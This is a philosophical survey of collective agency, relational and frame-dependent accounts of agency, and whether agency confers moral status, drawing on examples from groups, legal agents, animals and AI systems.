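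de Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, argues that these groups can't have moral duties even if they are agents. The reasoning, called the Update Argument, is as follows:

- Only something that can control its behavior in light of its moral understanding has duties.
- This requires enough positive and negative control over changes to its goals.
- Groups without a decision procedure lack negative control.
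- So these groups have no duties.

Positive control is the ability to form and change one's goals and to act on them. Negative control means that no other agent can arbitrarily decide whether one's goals change. De Haan imagines John, who has a device in his brain that lets a neuroscientist block any change in his intentions. John notices his boat is leaking oil and tries to give up his plan to go out in it, but the neuroscientist blocks the change. The oil endangers the fish in the lake. John starts to rescue them one by one, then finds a pump that could clean up the spill, and this time the neuroscientist lets him change his plan. De Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold John to moral duties at any point, since it is never up to him whether he does what is right.

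In an unorganized group, the members have the same power as the neuroscientist. On Gilbert's view, people who agreed to do something together can normally cancel it only together, so if three friends agreed to go for a walk, any one of them can keep the group's intention in place. Letting a majority cancel it doesn't help. Suppose 1,000 of 1,500 rioters decide to stop and clean up the mess while 500 go on rioting. De Haan thinks the 500 are still the original mob, now smaller, and the other 1,000 have started a new group. Since the mob's identity depends on its goal, a large enough minority can always prevent it from changing that goal. A company doesn't have this problem, because its members have authorized the board to change its goals.

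A jury that needs a unanimous verdict is a difficult case for this argument because it is an organized group, yet any juror can prevent it from reaching a verdict. De Haan could answer that the jurors accepted a procedure that gives each of them a veto, whereas the rioters never gave each other that power. Accepting the procedure makes the veto less arbitrary, but it doesn't give the jury more control over its decisions. It is also unclear whether a member who blocks a change is like a manipulator, since the neuroscientist interferes with John from outside, while the rioters make up the mob.

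If the argument succeeds, each rioter still has a duty to stop. De Haan suggests that what we call a mob's duty is really a set of individual duties that depend on one another.

Being organized isn't enough to give a group duties either. List and Pettit think a group can be responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and it has control over what it chooses. A company could stop meeting these conditions by changing its rules so that nobody could raise moral concerns. It might still pursue profits very effectively, and so remain an agent, but it would no longer be a moral agent. De Haan argues that this wouldn't excuse the company permanently. It can always regain the lost ability by changing its rules again, and we can then hold it responsible for having given the ability up.

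### A causal test

French, List and Pettit look at how a group reaches decisions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, look only at whether we can predict a group's behavior by treating it as a single agent. Their test has five steps:

1. Make a detailed model of the members and their surroundings. Each variable in the model has a rule that determines how it gets its value, and an intervention changes one or more of these rules.
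2. Define an agent. In the main version of the test, a decision rule belongs to an agent if, whatever the other rules are, it does as well as possible at promoting some quantity, called the agent's utility.
3. Make a simpler model of the same situation, in which one decision can stand for the decisions of several members. Specify how to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one.
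4. Check that the two models agree, both when nobody intervenes and after every intervention that we can translate.
5. See whether the decision rule that stands for the group in the simple model meets the definition of an agent. If it does, we can treat the group as a collective agent.

In symbols, step 4 requires that:

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

V stands for the variables in the detailed model, V* for those in the simple model, and y for an intervention. The function τ translates outcomes and ω translates interventions.

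One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, while the critic's depends on the accuracy of its predictions, so neither has the actual reward as its goal. Suppose that going left earns 5 points and going right earns 3. The critic predicts this, and the actor goes left. If someone then cuts the reward for going left to 1 point, the critic revises its predictions and the actor goes right. A single agent that had the reward as its goal would also have switched, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with just one such agent passes the test. Unlike the blind man and the lame man, who shared a goal, the actor and the critic together pursue a goal that neither of them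 has.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect.

| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
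|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting charges people for the costs their votes impose on others, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. Median voting picks the middle proposal. The countries behaved much like single agents under either method, but not when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone.

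The criterion doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right standard for an approximate match depends on context, so there is no general answer to whether an improvement of 88.6% is enough. Some groups also count as agents under one definition of rationality but not under another.

We also have to decide which utilities to allow. If an agent's utility is the same whatever happens, every action promotes it equally well, so anything meets the definition in step 2. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior sometimes changes when the rules around it change. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' rules never respond to changes elsewhere. They don't yet have a general theory of when collective agents will emerge.

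A deeper problem is that we can't tell from successful predictions whether a group is acting or one person is acting through it. A country with a permanent dictator would pass the test perfectly. In the simulation, a country's utility has the same mathematical form as a citizen's, so the country would behave exactly as the dictator wanted. An individualist would say that only the dictator was deciding.

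### Too many boundaries

To use the causal test, we first have to choose which parts to treat as a group. Some researchers in active inference look for a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. The crew of a submarine, for example, learn about the sea only through their instruments and affect it only through the propeller and the rudder. If we already know the state of this equipment, knowing more about the sea tells us nothing further about the crew:

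P(inside | boundary, outside) = P(inside | boundary)

Hallgren (2025) points out in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that boundaries of this kind exist at every scale. Cells, organs and whole organisms have them, and organizations and countries may too. Hallgren calls this the "promiscuity problem". If every such boundary marked an agent, a person's liver would be an agent, and so might a company's mailroom. A boundary separates an inside from an outside, but what is inside need not have a goal or do anything to achieve one.

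Hallgren considers choosing between scales using Erik Hoel's work on causal emergence. Hoel's measure, effective information, is roughly how much a system's present state determines its next one, and the proposal is to look for agents at the scale where this is greatest. Suppose a lamp has four internal states. In three of them the lamp is on, and it jumps at random among these three. In the fourth it is off and stays off. If we set each of the four states equally often, the state we set gives us about 0.81 bits of information about the next one. If we describe the lamp only as on or off, and set each equally often, we get 1 bit. The simpler description has higher effective information because it leaves out the random jumps.

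But the lamp isn't an agent at either scale, so the measure can at most help us decide where to look for one. Hallgren adds that we would need to know how the system behaves at every scale we want to compare, and that the measure doesn't determine which scales to consider. If agents exist only at the scale with the highest score, a company and its employees can't both be agents unless their scores are tied, which is a difficulty for anyone who believes in group agents.

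## Must an agent in one collective be an agent in every collective?

Most people belong to several collectives at once. A nurse may run a hospital ward, sit on a town council where the other members ignore her, and be one of 60,000 people in a football stadium. She decides a lot on the ward and almost nothing in the stadium, so someone might say she is an agent at work and just part of the crowd at the match.

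Whether an agent in one collective must be an agent in every collective depends on what sort of property agency is. A suitcase has the same mass on the Moon as on Earth, but it weighs about a sixth as much there, because weight also depends on what else is nearby. On some accounts, agency is like mass. A thing is an agent if it has certain abilities, and it remains one wherever it goes. Soltanzadeh (2024) calls these accounts "capacity-based" in *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*. The standard conception and the functional definition are both capacity-based. On relational accounts, agency is more like weight, because it depends on how a thing affects or relates to others.

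### Agency as impact

The French sociologist Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to how things turn out is an agent. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, quote some of his examples, including a hammer, a cat and a rug. For Karen Barad, agency belongs to relationships, not to the things they connect. Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks people and technologies have agency only in combination. Hanson describes a similar view, called extended agency, with the example of a student who looks up a book in a library's online catalog. An individualist would say that only the student acts, whereas on the extended view the student and the catalog carry out the search together.

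Soltanzadeh objects that if only combinations are agents, it is hard to say where a combination ends. Suppose a soldier watches for missiles on a radar screen. The soldier and the radar belong to an air defense unit, the unit belongs to an army, and the army may belong to an alliance. If nothing inside a combination can be an agent, the only agent left may be the alliance, and that would not help a court determine who fired.

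Soltanzadeh therefore allows agents at every level, from the radar to the army, and defines an agent as anything whose impact plays a part in the lives of the people who attribute agency to it. An asteroid that hits a planet in another galaxy is not an agent, but a die can be one if someone throws it to decide what to wear.

On this account, the same thing can be an agent in one collective and not in another. If one doctor ignores an ultrasound scan and another bases a diagnosis on it, the ultrasound machine is an agent only for the second doctor, though it produced the same images for both. Soltanzadeh says the same about people. A technician whose ideas about safe products are ignored at one company and adopted at another has a different status as an agent at each.

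### Soltanzadeh's objections to capacity-based accounts

One of Soltanzadeh's three objections is that the capacities for thinking and deciding often belong to people and their tools together. The soldier needs the radar to see a distant missile, and the radar can't order anyone to shoot it down. But a capacity-based account can accept that the pair has a capacity that neither has alone, as it can for a company. That doesn't mean the soldier couldn't act before using the radar.

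Soltanzadeh also points out that machines can weaken people's capacities. People who work with automated systems tend to trust the system over what they see themselves, and their skills fade as they hand over more tasks. Soltanzadeh thinks that capacity-based accounts can't explain this, partly because they treat an agent's status as permanent. But these accounts can allow an agent's status to change, because capacities can be lost, as when a pilot forgets how to land without the autopilot.

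The objection Soltanzadeh considers most fundamental is that people have many capacities, and the ones that matter for agency may not be the ones that determine what happens. A person supervising a machine can concentrate and step in when something goes wrong, but can also become tired, frightened or careless. A law that requires human supervision therefore doesn't guarantee good supervision. This is a serious problem for such laws, but not for the claim that the supervisor is an agent, because a person can have a capacity and still fail to use it.

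### The prisoner and the castaway

Relational accounts have more trouble with people who can act but whose actions don't affect anyone. Suppose kidnappers gag a woman and tie her to a chair. She still seems to be an agent, just as a temporarily unconscious person does. A relational account can explain this case because she affects the kidnappers, who had to tie her up and now have to guard her.

A case in which nobody is affected is harder to explain. Soltanzadeh accepts that an alien hermit who spends its life thinking on a remote planet is not an agent, whatever its abilities, because it plays no part in any human activity. The same reasoning seems to apply to a castaway who builds a hut, catches fish for ten years and dies before anyone finds the island. If a ship's crew discovers the hut a century later, the castaway then affects someone, and so seems to become an agent long after dying.

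One could reply that the castaway's actions affect the castaway. But if that is enough, the hermit's thoughts may also be enough. One could also say that the castaway would have affected other people had they been there, but then agency depends on what the castaway was able to do, which is the capacity-based view.

Soltanzadeh wants a definition that helps explain how people and machines work together and helps governments regulate them, not one that suits every purpose. Soltanzadeh grants that capacity-based accounts work well for human rights, because a slave and a feudal lord have the same rights however much influence each has. For regulation, it does matter whether a doctor relies on a machine, but we can describe the machine's impact without calling it an agent. Brey (2014) does this by describing artifacts as "moral factors" that can affect moral outcomes without being moral agents.

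### Four ways to read the question

If someone asks whether the nurse is an agent on the town council, they may want to know:

- whether she has the capacity to act
- whether she can exercise it there
- whether the council recognizes her as having a role
- whether what the council does depends on her

Her capacity to act is the same on the ward, on the council and in the stadium, unless joining one of those groups changes it. A cult that drugged its members might damage their capacity to act, but the damage would remain when they were outside the cult, at least until the drug wore off.

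For machines, this answer assumes we move the whole system. Suppose two companies use the same language model. One gives it a goal, a memory and software tools, and the other uses it only to suggest the next word in a text message. Under the functional definition, the first company may have an agent and the second may not. But the first company has built a larger system around the shared model, so the example doesn't show that an agent can lose its status by changing companies.

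Whether the nurse can exercise her capacity depends on the collective and on what she is trying to do. If the council's rules forbid her to speak, she can still vote or walk out. In the stadium she can cheer, but she can't substitute a player. Someone who says she isn't an agent there probably means she can't do what most affects the result.

### Agents in law

A person can also have a recognized role in one collective and not in another. In law and economics, an agent is often someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give as examples company directors, who act for shareholders, and attorneys, who act for clients. An attorney who represents the buyer of a house is the buyer's agent and not the seller's. If the buyer fires her, she stops being the buyer's agent but keeps her abilities.

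The law also decides whose actions have legal effects. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, which is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end them by acting. A newborn can inherit a house but can't sell it, so the newborn is a legal person but not yet a legal agent, at least not to the extent that an adult is. Countries set different minimum ages for signing binding contracts, so a 17-year-old may be able to rent an apartment in one country and not in another.

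Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency by drawing on Kant. Law is about how people's actions affect one another, while morality is also about their motives. Fourie then combines this distinction with two others, between individuals and collectives and between humans and non-humans, and judges how widely accepted each combination is:

| Who or what acts | As a legal agent | As a moral agent |
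|---|---|---|
| A human individual | Conventional | Conventional |
| A collective of humans, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Conventional | Contested |
| A non-human individual, such as an animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

A company counts as non-human here because the law treats it as separate from its members. Nobody doubts that a company can sign a contract, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be morally at fault for breaking one, so the two kinds of agency need separate columns.

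Fourie suggests considering legal agency for some AI systems, because their actions may be impossible to trace to any particular human decision. This would add to the responsibility of the people who build and use them, not replace it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal form for AI agents. The proposal assumes that these systems behave in complex ways that tend to bring about certain results, but not that they feel anything when they fail.

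Recognition can't replace the other requirements altogether. A parliament could make a river a legal person that can own land, but the river's representatives would have to act for it, for example by signing documents. Recognition also isn't necessary for acting. A 15-year-old who signs a lease may not be bound by it, but has still signed it.

### The party with one seat

On the remaining reading, the question is whether a collective's actions depend on a particular member. We can test members the same way we test capacities. For example, a party is critical to a coalition if the coalition would lose its majority without it.

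Suppose a parliament has 100 seats and a majority needs 51. Party A has 50 seats, party B has 49 and party C has 1. Then one member of B moves to A, so A has 51, B has 48 and C still has 1. The table leaves out B alone and C alone, which never have a majority.

| Coalition | Seats before the move | Critical parties | Seats after the move | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | No majority | 51 | A |
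| A and B | 99 | A and B | 99 | A |
| A and C | 51 | A and C | 52 | A |
| B and C | 50 | No majority | 49 | No majority |
| A, B and C | 100 | A | 100 | A |

Before the move, A is critical in three coalitions, and B and C are critical in one each, although B has 49 times as many seats as C. After the move, A is critical in all four winning coalitions, and B and C are critical in none.

So a party's influence depends on both its own size and how the other seats are divided. The count is only a rough guide to influence, since it treats all coalitions as equally likely. If A would never work with C, then C has no influence in practice even before the move. But nothing about C itself changes when the member of B joins A. Its one member still reads the bills, makes up her mind and votes. It would be odd to say that she stopped being an agent because someone in another party changed sides.

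An agent can act without being critical. Suppose the parties have 40, 30 and 30 seats and all vote for a bill. The bill would still pass if any one of them voted against it, so none is critical. If only critical parties acted, nobody would have passed the bill.

Being critical to the result isn't sufficient either. If a parliamentary vote on a bill is tied at 50 to 50 and the rules call for a coin toss, the result depends on the coin. Soltanzadeh would be willing to call the coin an agent, since a die can be one. But unlike the members of parliament, the coin didn't weigh the arguments for the bill.

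Soltanzadeh also treats degrees of impact as degrees of agency. On this view, an AI system that diagnoses patients could have more agency than a doctor who simply accepts its diagnoses, even though the doctor formally makes the decision. This is a useful warning about who is really deciding. But if the hospital switched off the system, the doctor's influence would increase at once, though they might need years to relearn how to diagnose patients alone. Influence and capacity can change separately, so we can't infer one from the other.

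### The intentional stance

Influence depends on a thing's surroundings, but it need not depend on who is describing it. Similarly, a suitcase weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, no matter who weighs it. Some philosophers and scientists, however, think agency depends partly on the describer. If they are right, people might disagree about whether the nurse is an agent even when they are considering the same collective.

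Much of this work starts from Dennett's "intentional stance". *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. If someone filled the clock with liquid helium, we would need the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what serves those wants.

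With people, animals and chess programs, the intentional stance often gives us predictions that we couldn't practically get in any other way. But it seems to work for anything. Dennett jokes that the lectern in his lecture hall may believe it is at the center of the civilized world and want to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. We already knew that, and invented the beliefs to fit.

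This might make agency depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone, without thinking about beliefs. He argues that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares by phone using countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with nearly the same effect on the market. Someone who tracks only the particles won't see what these movements have in common.

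*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point about an animal that looks for food in many ways, responding to different things it senses each time. Its chemistry may explain each episode, but no single chemical explanation is likely to cover all the episodes and nothing else. The episodes are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) suggests a more general reason to take such patterns seriously. A description in terms of beliefs and intentions may have regularities that the physical description lacks, so they needn't be illusions caused by our ignorance of the physics.

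Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is objective. Orseau and colleagues give the observer a larger role. They think that whether to call something an agent depends partly on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. On their view, a thermostat might be an agent for a child and a device for an engineer. Dennett explicitly rejects the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

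Dennett's discussion of thermostats is also relevant to moving between collectives. If we disconnect a thermostat from the boiler and attach it to a water tank, the state that meant the room was cold now means the tank is low. A simple device's "beliefs" therefore depend on what we connect it to. Dennett imagines adding ways for the thermostat to see people shivering, learn which city it is in and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more we add, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything else, because it would detect the change and adjust. A nurse who goes from the ward to the council meeting likewise recognizes that the councilors are not patients.

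### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, give a more formal account of how descriptions differ. They define an observable as a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Someone tasting a wine might record its color, acidity and fruit, while someone buying the same wine needs the maker, vintage and price, so the two use different levels of abstraction.

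In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders say that whether something is an agent depends on the level. At the chosen level, it must:

- respond to a stimulus by changing its state
- be able to change its state without a stimulus
- be able to change the rules by which its state changes

The third condition raises the same problem as the adaptive memristor, because we can often describe a change either as a new rule or as a new state under a fixed rule. Suppose an email program learns to recognize spam and sometimes sorts old messages unprompted. It may therefore be an agent at its users' level but not at the level of engineers who see the fixed formula behind its learning.

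This doesn't make all levels equally good, because one level can leave out something that matters and that another can supply. Floridi and Sanders describe watching a chess game while seeing only which column each piece is in, not which row. A rook moving along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random. Seeing only the rows causes similar problems, but combining the two views recovers the whole game.

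We can also apply the same levels to different questions. Floridi and Sanders used them to argue that computers are or may soon be moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses them to highlight how computers differ from human moral agents.

### Is agency frame-dependent?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can't say whether anything is an agent without choosing a reference frame. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' account into four conditions. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice. An agent must meet all four, so if something clearly meets three, a choice about the fourth can decide whether it is an agent.

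Abel and colleagues use an example from the physicist Niels Bohr in their argument about boundaries. When a person holds a stick, we can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. In a learning program, we can likewise include a whole neural network or only its last few layers. But a different boundary may just pick out a different system. A blind man feeling his way with a stick is an agent whether or not the stick is part of him. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and don't rely on boundaries alone.

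To find out whether a system is the source of its actions, we have to choose which causes to include in our model. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They also cite Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their own test for agents depends on the choice of variables. But some choices are mistakes, such as leaving the wrecking ball out of the model. The wall then seems to fall by itself, and we can't predict when. Including the ball isn't arbitrary, because it improves the model.

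The premise about goals matters most because Abel and colleagues apply it to nearly all systems with inputs and outputs. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. As with the causal test for groups, any behavior fits a "goal" that makes every outcome equally good. We need a further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that it is hard to say exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry. They also imagine a grid where the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. If its supposed goal is to reach the black hole, random wandering works as well as the best plan. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system.

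But scientists often need a principle to choose between explanations that fit the same data. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but that doesn't make the shape of a planet's orbit arbitrary. Experiments can also rule out some goals. We can move the cheese or feed the mouse first and see how it responds, much as psychologists tested rats by making them dislike the food they had worked for. These tests may not reveal whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or food in general, but it has a goal in either case.

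Abel and colleagues' last premise concerns adaptation. Suppose a program turns left when it detects red and right when it detects green. We could say that it adapts to the color, or that it follows one fixed rule. These descriptions are compatible, and people who seem to disagree may be asking different questions, each with a definite answer. One is whether the program responds to its surroundings, and the other is whether it can learn a new response.

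A property can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A train may be moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to its passengers, but everyone can agree on whether it will hit the train ahead. To show that it is arbitrary whether the nurse is an agent, Abel and colleagues would need two equally good frames, one in which she is an agent and one in which she isn't. A list of the positions of her atoms doesn't include agents, but it doesn't imply that there are none. Abel and colleagues say they haven't worked out how to choose a frame, and that one option is to prefer frames that predict or explain more.

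Some researchers build the choice of frame into their definitions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and takes no position on whether a true agent needs anything more. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses the word "agent" for a pair consisting of a system and a problem it can be seen as solving. The same system may therefore belong to several such pairs, but in each one it must behave in a way that is consistent with solving the problem, and we can check whether it does.

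None of this shows that a person's agency changes from one collective to another. To compare the nurse on the ward with the nurse on the council, we should describe her the same way in both places. If we consider her beliefs and plans on the ward and only her vote on the council, we may find an agent in one place and not the other, but only because we changed the description.

The comparison may also be harder in some collectives. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one walks away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to guess which. A bluffing mouse looks less goal-directed even though it wants the cheese as much as before. A method that works when a mouse is alone can fail here, because what is best for each mouse depends on what the other does.

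### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle think agency arises when people treat something as an agent and hold it accountable, and they reject the idea that it is a property of an AI model. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who said that agency is not a measurable quantity and that researchers should study how it works in particular times and places. For example, the grammar of some languages gives clues about whom the speaker regards as an agent.

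Timaite and Castelle borrow a two-part account of agency from N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. One part is flexibility, which includes controlling one's behavior, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. The other is accountability, which includes being open to praise or blame and having a right or a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found that all six required control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition also required anticipation and a form of accountability, which was having duties to other agents.

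Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will call their products agents to avoid blame for what the products do. That is a good reason to ask who benefits from the word, but not to think that agency consists in being held accountable. A king whom nobody dares to question, for example, still acts when he starts a war.

People can also attribute agency by mistake. If villagers blame an old woman for a hailstorm and punish her, they hold her accountable for something she didn't cause. Timaite and Castelle also seem to need to distinguish attributed agency from actual agency. They criticize researchers who look for deception in language models, comparing them to witch doctors who use divination to discover hidden intentions. The comparison is a criticism only if people can find intentions where there are none. Yet Timaite and Castelle also say that, by their theory, language models are agents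 for these researchers.

Their account works better for recognized roles. They mention that California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Revoking a car's permission to drive does not change its ability to brake for a pedestrian.

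## What being an agent contributes to moral status

If California revokes a self-driving car's permission to operate, the company that owns the car may have a complaint, but hardly anyone thinks the car does. To have a complaint of its own, the car would need moral status, which means that it would have to matter for its own sake. Agency could be related to moral status in four ways:

- Agency is sufficient, so every agent has moral status.
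- Agency is necessary, so only agents have moral status.
- Agency is one ground among several, so agents have moral status because they are agents, and some other beings have it for other reasons.
- Agency is irrelevant, and moral status depends on something else.

Besides agency, the usual candidate for what gives a being moral status is sentience, meaning here the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers combine claims about agency's role, for example by holding that it is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. They also have different kinds of agency in mind, and a bacterium's agency is very unlike a judge's.

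### Intentional, reflective and rational agency

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have moral status, either because they are conscious or because they have "robust agency". They set aside thermostats and simple programs that learn to play tic-tac-toe, which are agents only in a broad sense. Robust agency has three levels:

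- Intentional agents pursue goals by means of beliefs, desires and intentions.
- Reflective agents can also have attitudes toward their own beliefs, desires and intentions, and so accept or reject them.
- Rational agents can also assess whether their attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles to act on.

A dog that wants food and goes to its bowl is plausibly an intentional agent. Frankfurt's smoker, who wishes his craving would go away, is a reflective agent. If he also decides that smoking near his children is wrong and makes it a rule not to, he is a rational agent.

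Long and colleagues give a reason why each level of agency might be enough for moral status. If an intentional agent has desires, its life plausibly goes better when it gets what it wants. Some philosophers think this is true even if it never feels the difference, which would explain how people can be harmed after they die. Reflective agents can make a desire their own by endorsing it, and can care about how they relate to others. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and in the Kantian tradition we owe them respect as well as compassion.

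Even if we can harm the dead, that doesn't show that we could harm something that never felt anything. Suppose a woman asks her executor to burn her letters, and he publishes them after her funeral. If this harms her, a harm needn't be felt. But she had feelings while she was alive, and she cared about the letters.

Long and colleagues claim only a realistic possibility of AI systems having moral status through robust agency. It is uncertain both whether robust agency is enough for moral status and whether a given system has it. If we thought there was a 20% chance that it is enough and a 50% chance that a particular system has it, that system would have a 10% chance of having moral status for this reason. They think such possibilities are serious enough for AI companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

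One of their examples is Voyager, a program built on a language model that played the video game Minecraft. It set its own goals, wrote code to achieve them and kept a library of the skills it had learned. They concluded only that such programs had important elements of robust agency. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, because they work within objectives that people programmed in advance. This objection is harder to apply to Voyager, although people gave it the overall task of exploring the game.

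### Wilcox on agency and sentience

If agency is necessary for moral status, animals that can suffer but can't act seem to be left out. If it is sufficient, agents that feel nothing seem to be included. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, holds that agency is both necessary and sufficient, and argues that neither kind of being exists. By agency, Wilcox means the capacity for intentional action. The argument that sentient beings are agents is roughly:

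- Sentient beings have pleasant or unpleasant feelings.
- Having such feelings requires having desires, or states that work like desires.
- Beings with desires can also represent their surroundings well enough to act on those desires.
- Acting on a desire and a representation is acting for a reason, and so is intentional action.
- So sentient beings are agents.

Wilcox supports the link between feelings and desires with a theory that a sensation gives us pleasure only if we want it for its own sake. On this theory, a farmer who tastes a cherry only to find out whether the crop is ripe gets what he wants but no pleasure from the taste. Rats, fish and many other animals seem to have mental maps of their surroundings that guide them even if they have no beliefs in a strict sense. They also don't need to think about their reasons. A professional tennis player chooses shots for good or bad reasons,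 but has no time to consider them and often can't reconstruct them afterward.

Wilcox also argues in the other direction:

- An agent must want at least one thing for its own sake, since otherwise it would have no reason to do anything.
- Satisfying such a desire produces a pleasant feeling.
- So agents are sentient.

The claim that satisfying a desire produces a pleasant feeling is the weakest part of the argument. Even if pleasure always comes from getting something we want for its own sake, getting such a thing may not always bring pleasure. You might want a lost hiker to survive and never learn that she did. Wilcox could reply that agents must at least be able to feel pleasure when they know they have got what they want. But someone who believes in agents without feelings denies this, and the theory of pleasure doesn't settle the disagreement.

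Wilcox argues that even if agents and sentient beings are the same beings, agency explains some of what we owe them. Suppose you keep a cat indoors when it wants to go out, and its life is no worse as a result. People who base moral status on sentience usually object to interference only if it makes an animal worse off. Wilcox thinks that overriding the cat's choice can still wrong it, though its claim to choose is weaker than a person's because it understands less about the consequences. A defender of sentience could accept this and say that sentience determines whether we owe a being anything, while agency helps determine what we owe it.

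### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, and they think, remember and have projects, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans to give a small benefit to a sentient being. If he is right, a being can have moral status without being sentient.

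Delon, in *Agential value*, uses the Vulcans to support the following argument:

- All and only beings with welfare, whose lives can go well or badly for them, have moral status.
- It is good for agents to achieve their aims, and to plan, explore and play. It is bad for them if something thwarts their aims.
- So agents have welfare, and therefore moral status, even if they are not sentient.

Delon thinks agency is one of several grounds for moral status, since sentient beings have moral status whether or not they are agents. We could then recognize an animal's moral status without first finding out whether it can suffer. Delon, Cook and colleagues apply this to arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, in *Consider the agent in the arthropod*. Even if these animals feel nothing, they may have goals that we can frustrate.

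However, Vulcans are conscious, and that may be why killing them seems wrong. Chalmers thinks a being has moral status because it is conscious. The example is therefore evidence that moral status doesn't require pleasure or pain, but it isn't evidence that a robot or an insect with no experiences could matter for its own sake.

### Artemis

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, agrees that Vulcans have moral status but denies that they have welfare. Mogensen describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes fairly accurate judgments about what is worth doing, knows the relevant facts and acts accordingly. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen takes this to be enough for autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. But Artemis has no emotions, pleasures or pains. The argument is:

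- Nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings.
- A being can be autonomous without feelings.
- We owe autonomous beings respect for their choices, and this duty doesn't depend on their welfare.
- So a being can have moral status without having welfare.

To support the claim about welfare, Mogensen appeals to the idea that what is good for someone can't leave them emotionally indifferent. Suppose a lawyer sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but is miserable every time he visits one. Mogensen thinks the lawyer is wrong about what is good for him.

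Mogensen thinks Artemis could act for reasons even if she had no feelings. He discusses a man, invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees no point in it. The man's urge explains his behavior but doesn't make it sensible. Mogensen thinks either a feeling or a belief that something good would come of it could make it sensible, and Artemis can have such a belief.

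Our duty to respect people's choices seems to be more than a duty to promote their welfare. If you secretly put meat in your vegan housemate's stew for the sake of her health, you wrong her even if it does her good. This is true whether she avoids meat for her own benefit or because she thinks eating it is immoral. Killing someone also doesn't seem less wrong if they are old or unhappy, although they may lose less by dying.

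But the housemate does have welfare, and so does everyone else whose choices we normally respect. A critic could say that we owe respect only to beings for whom things can go well or badly, even though respecting them doesn't require us to make things go well for them. Mogensen sees no reason to add this condition, and if respect for choices really is independent of welfare, the critic needs to explain why we wouldn't owe it to beings without welfare.

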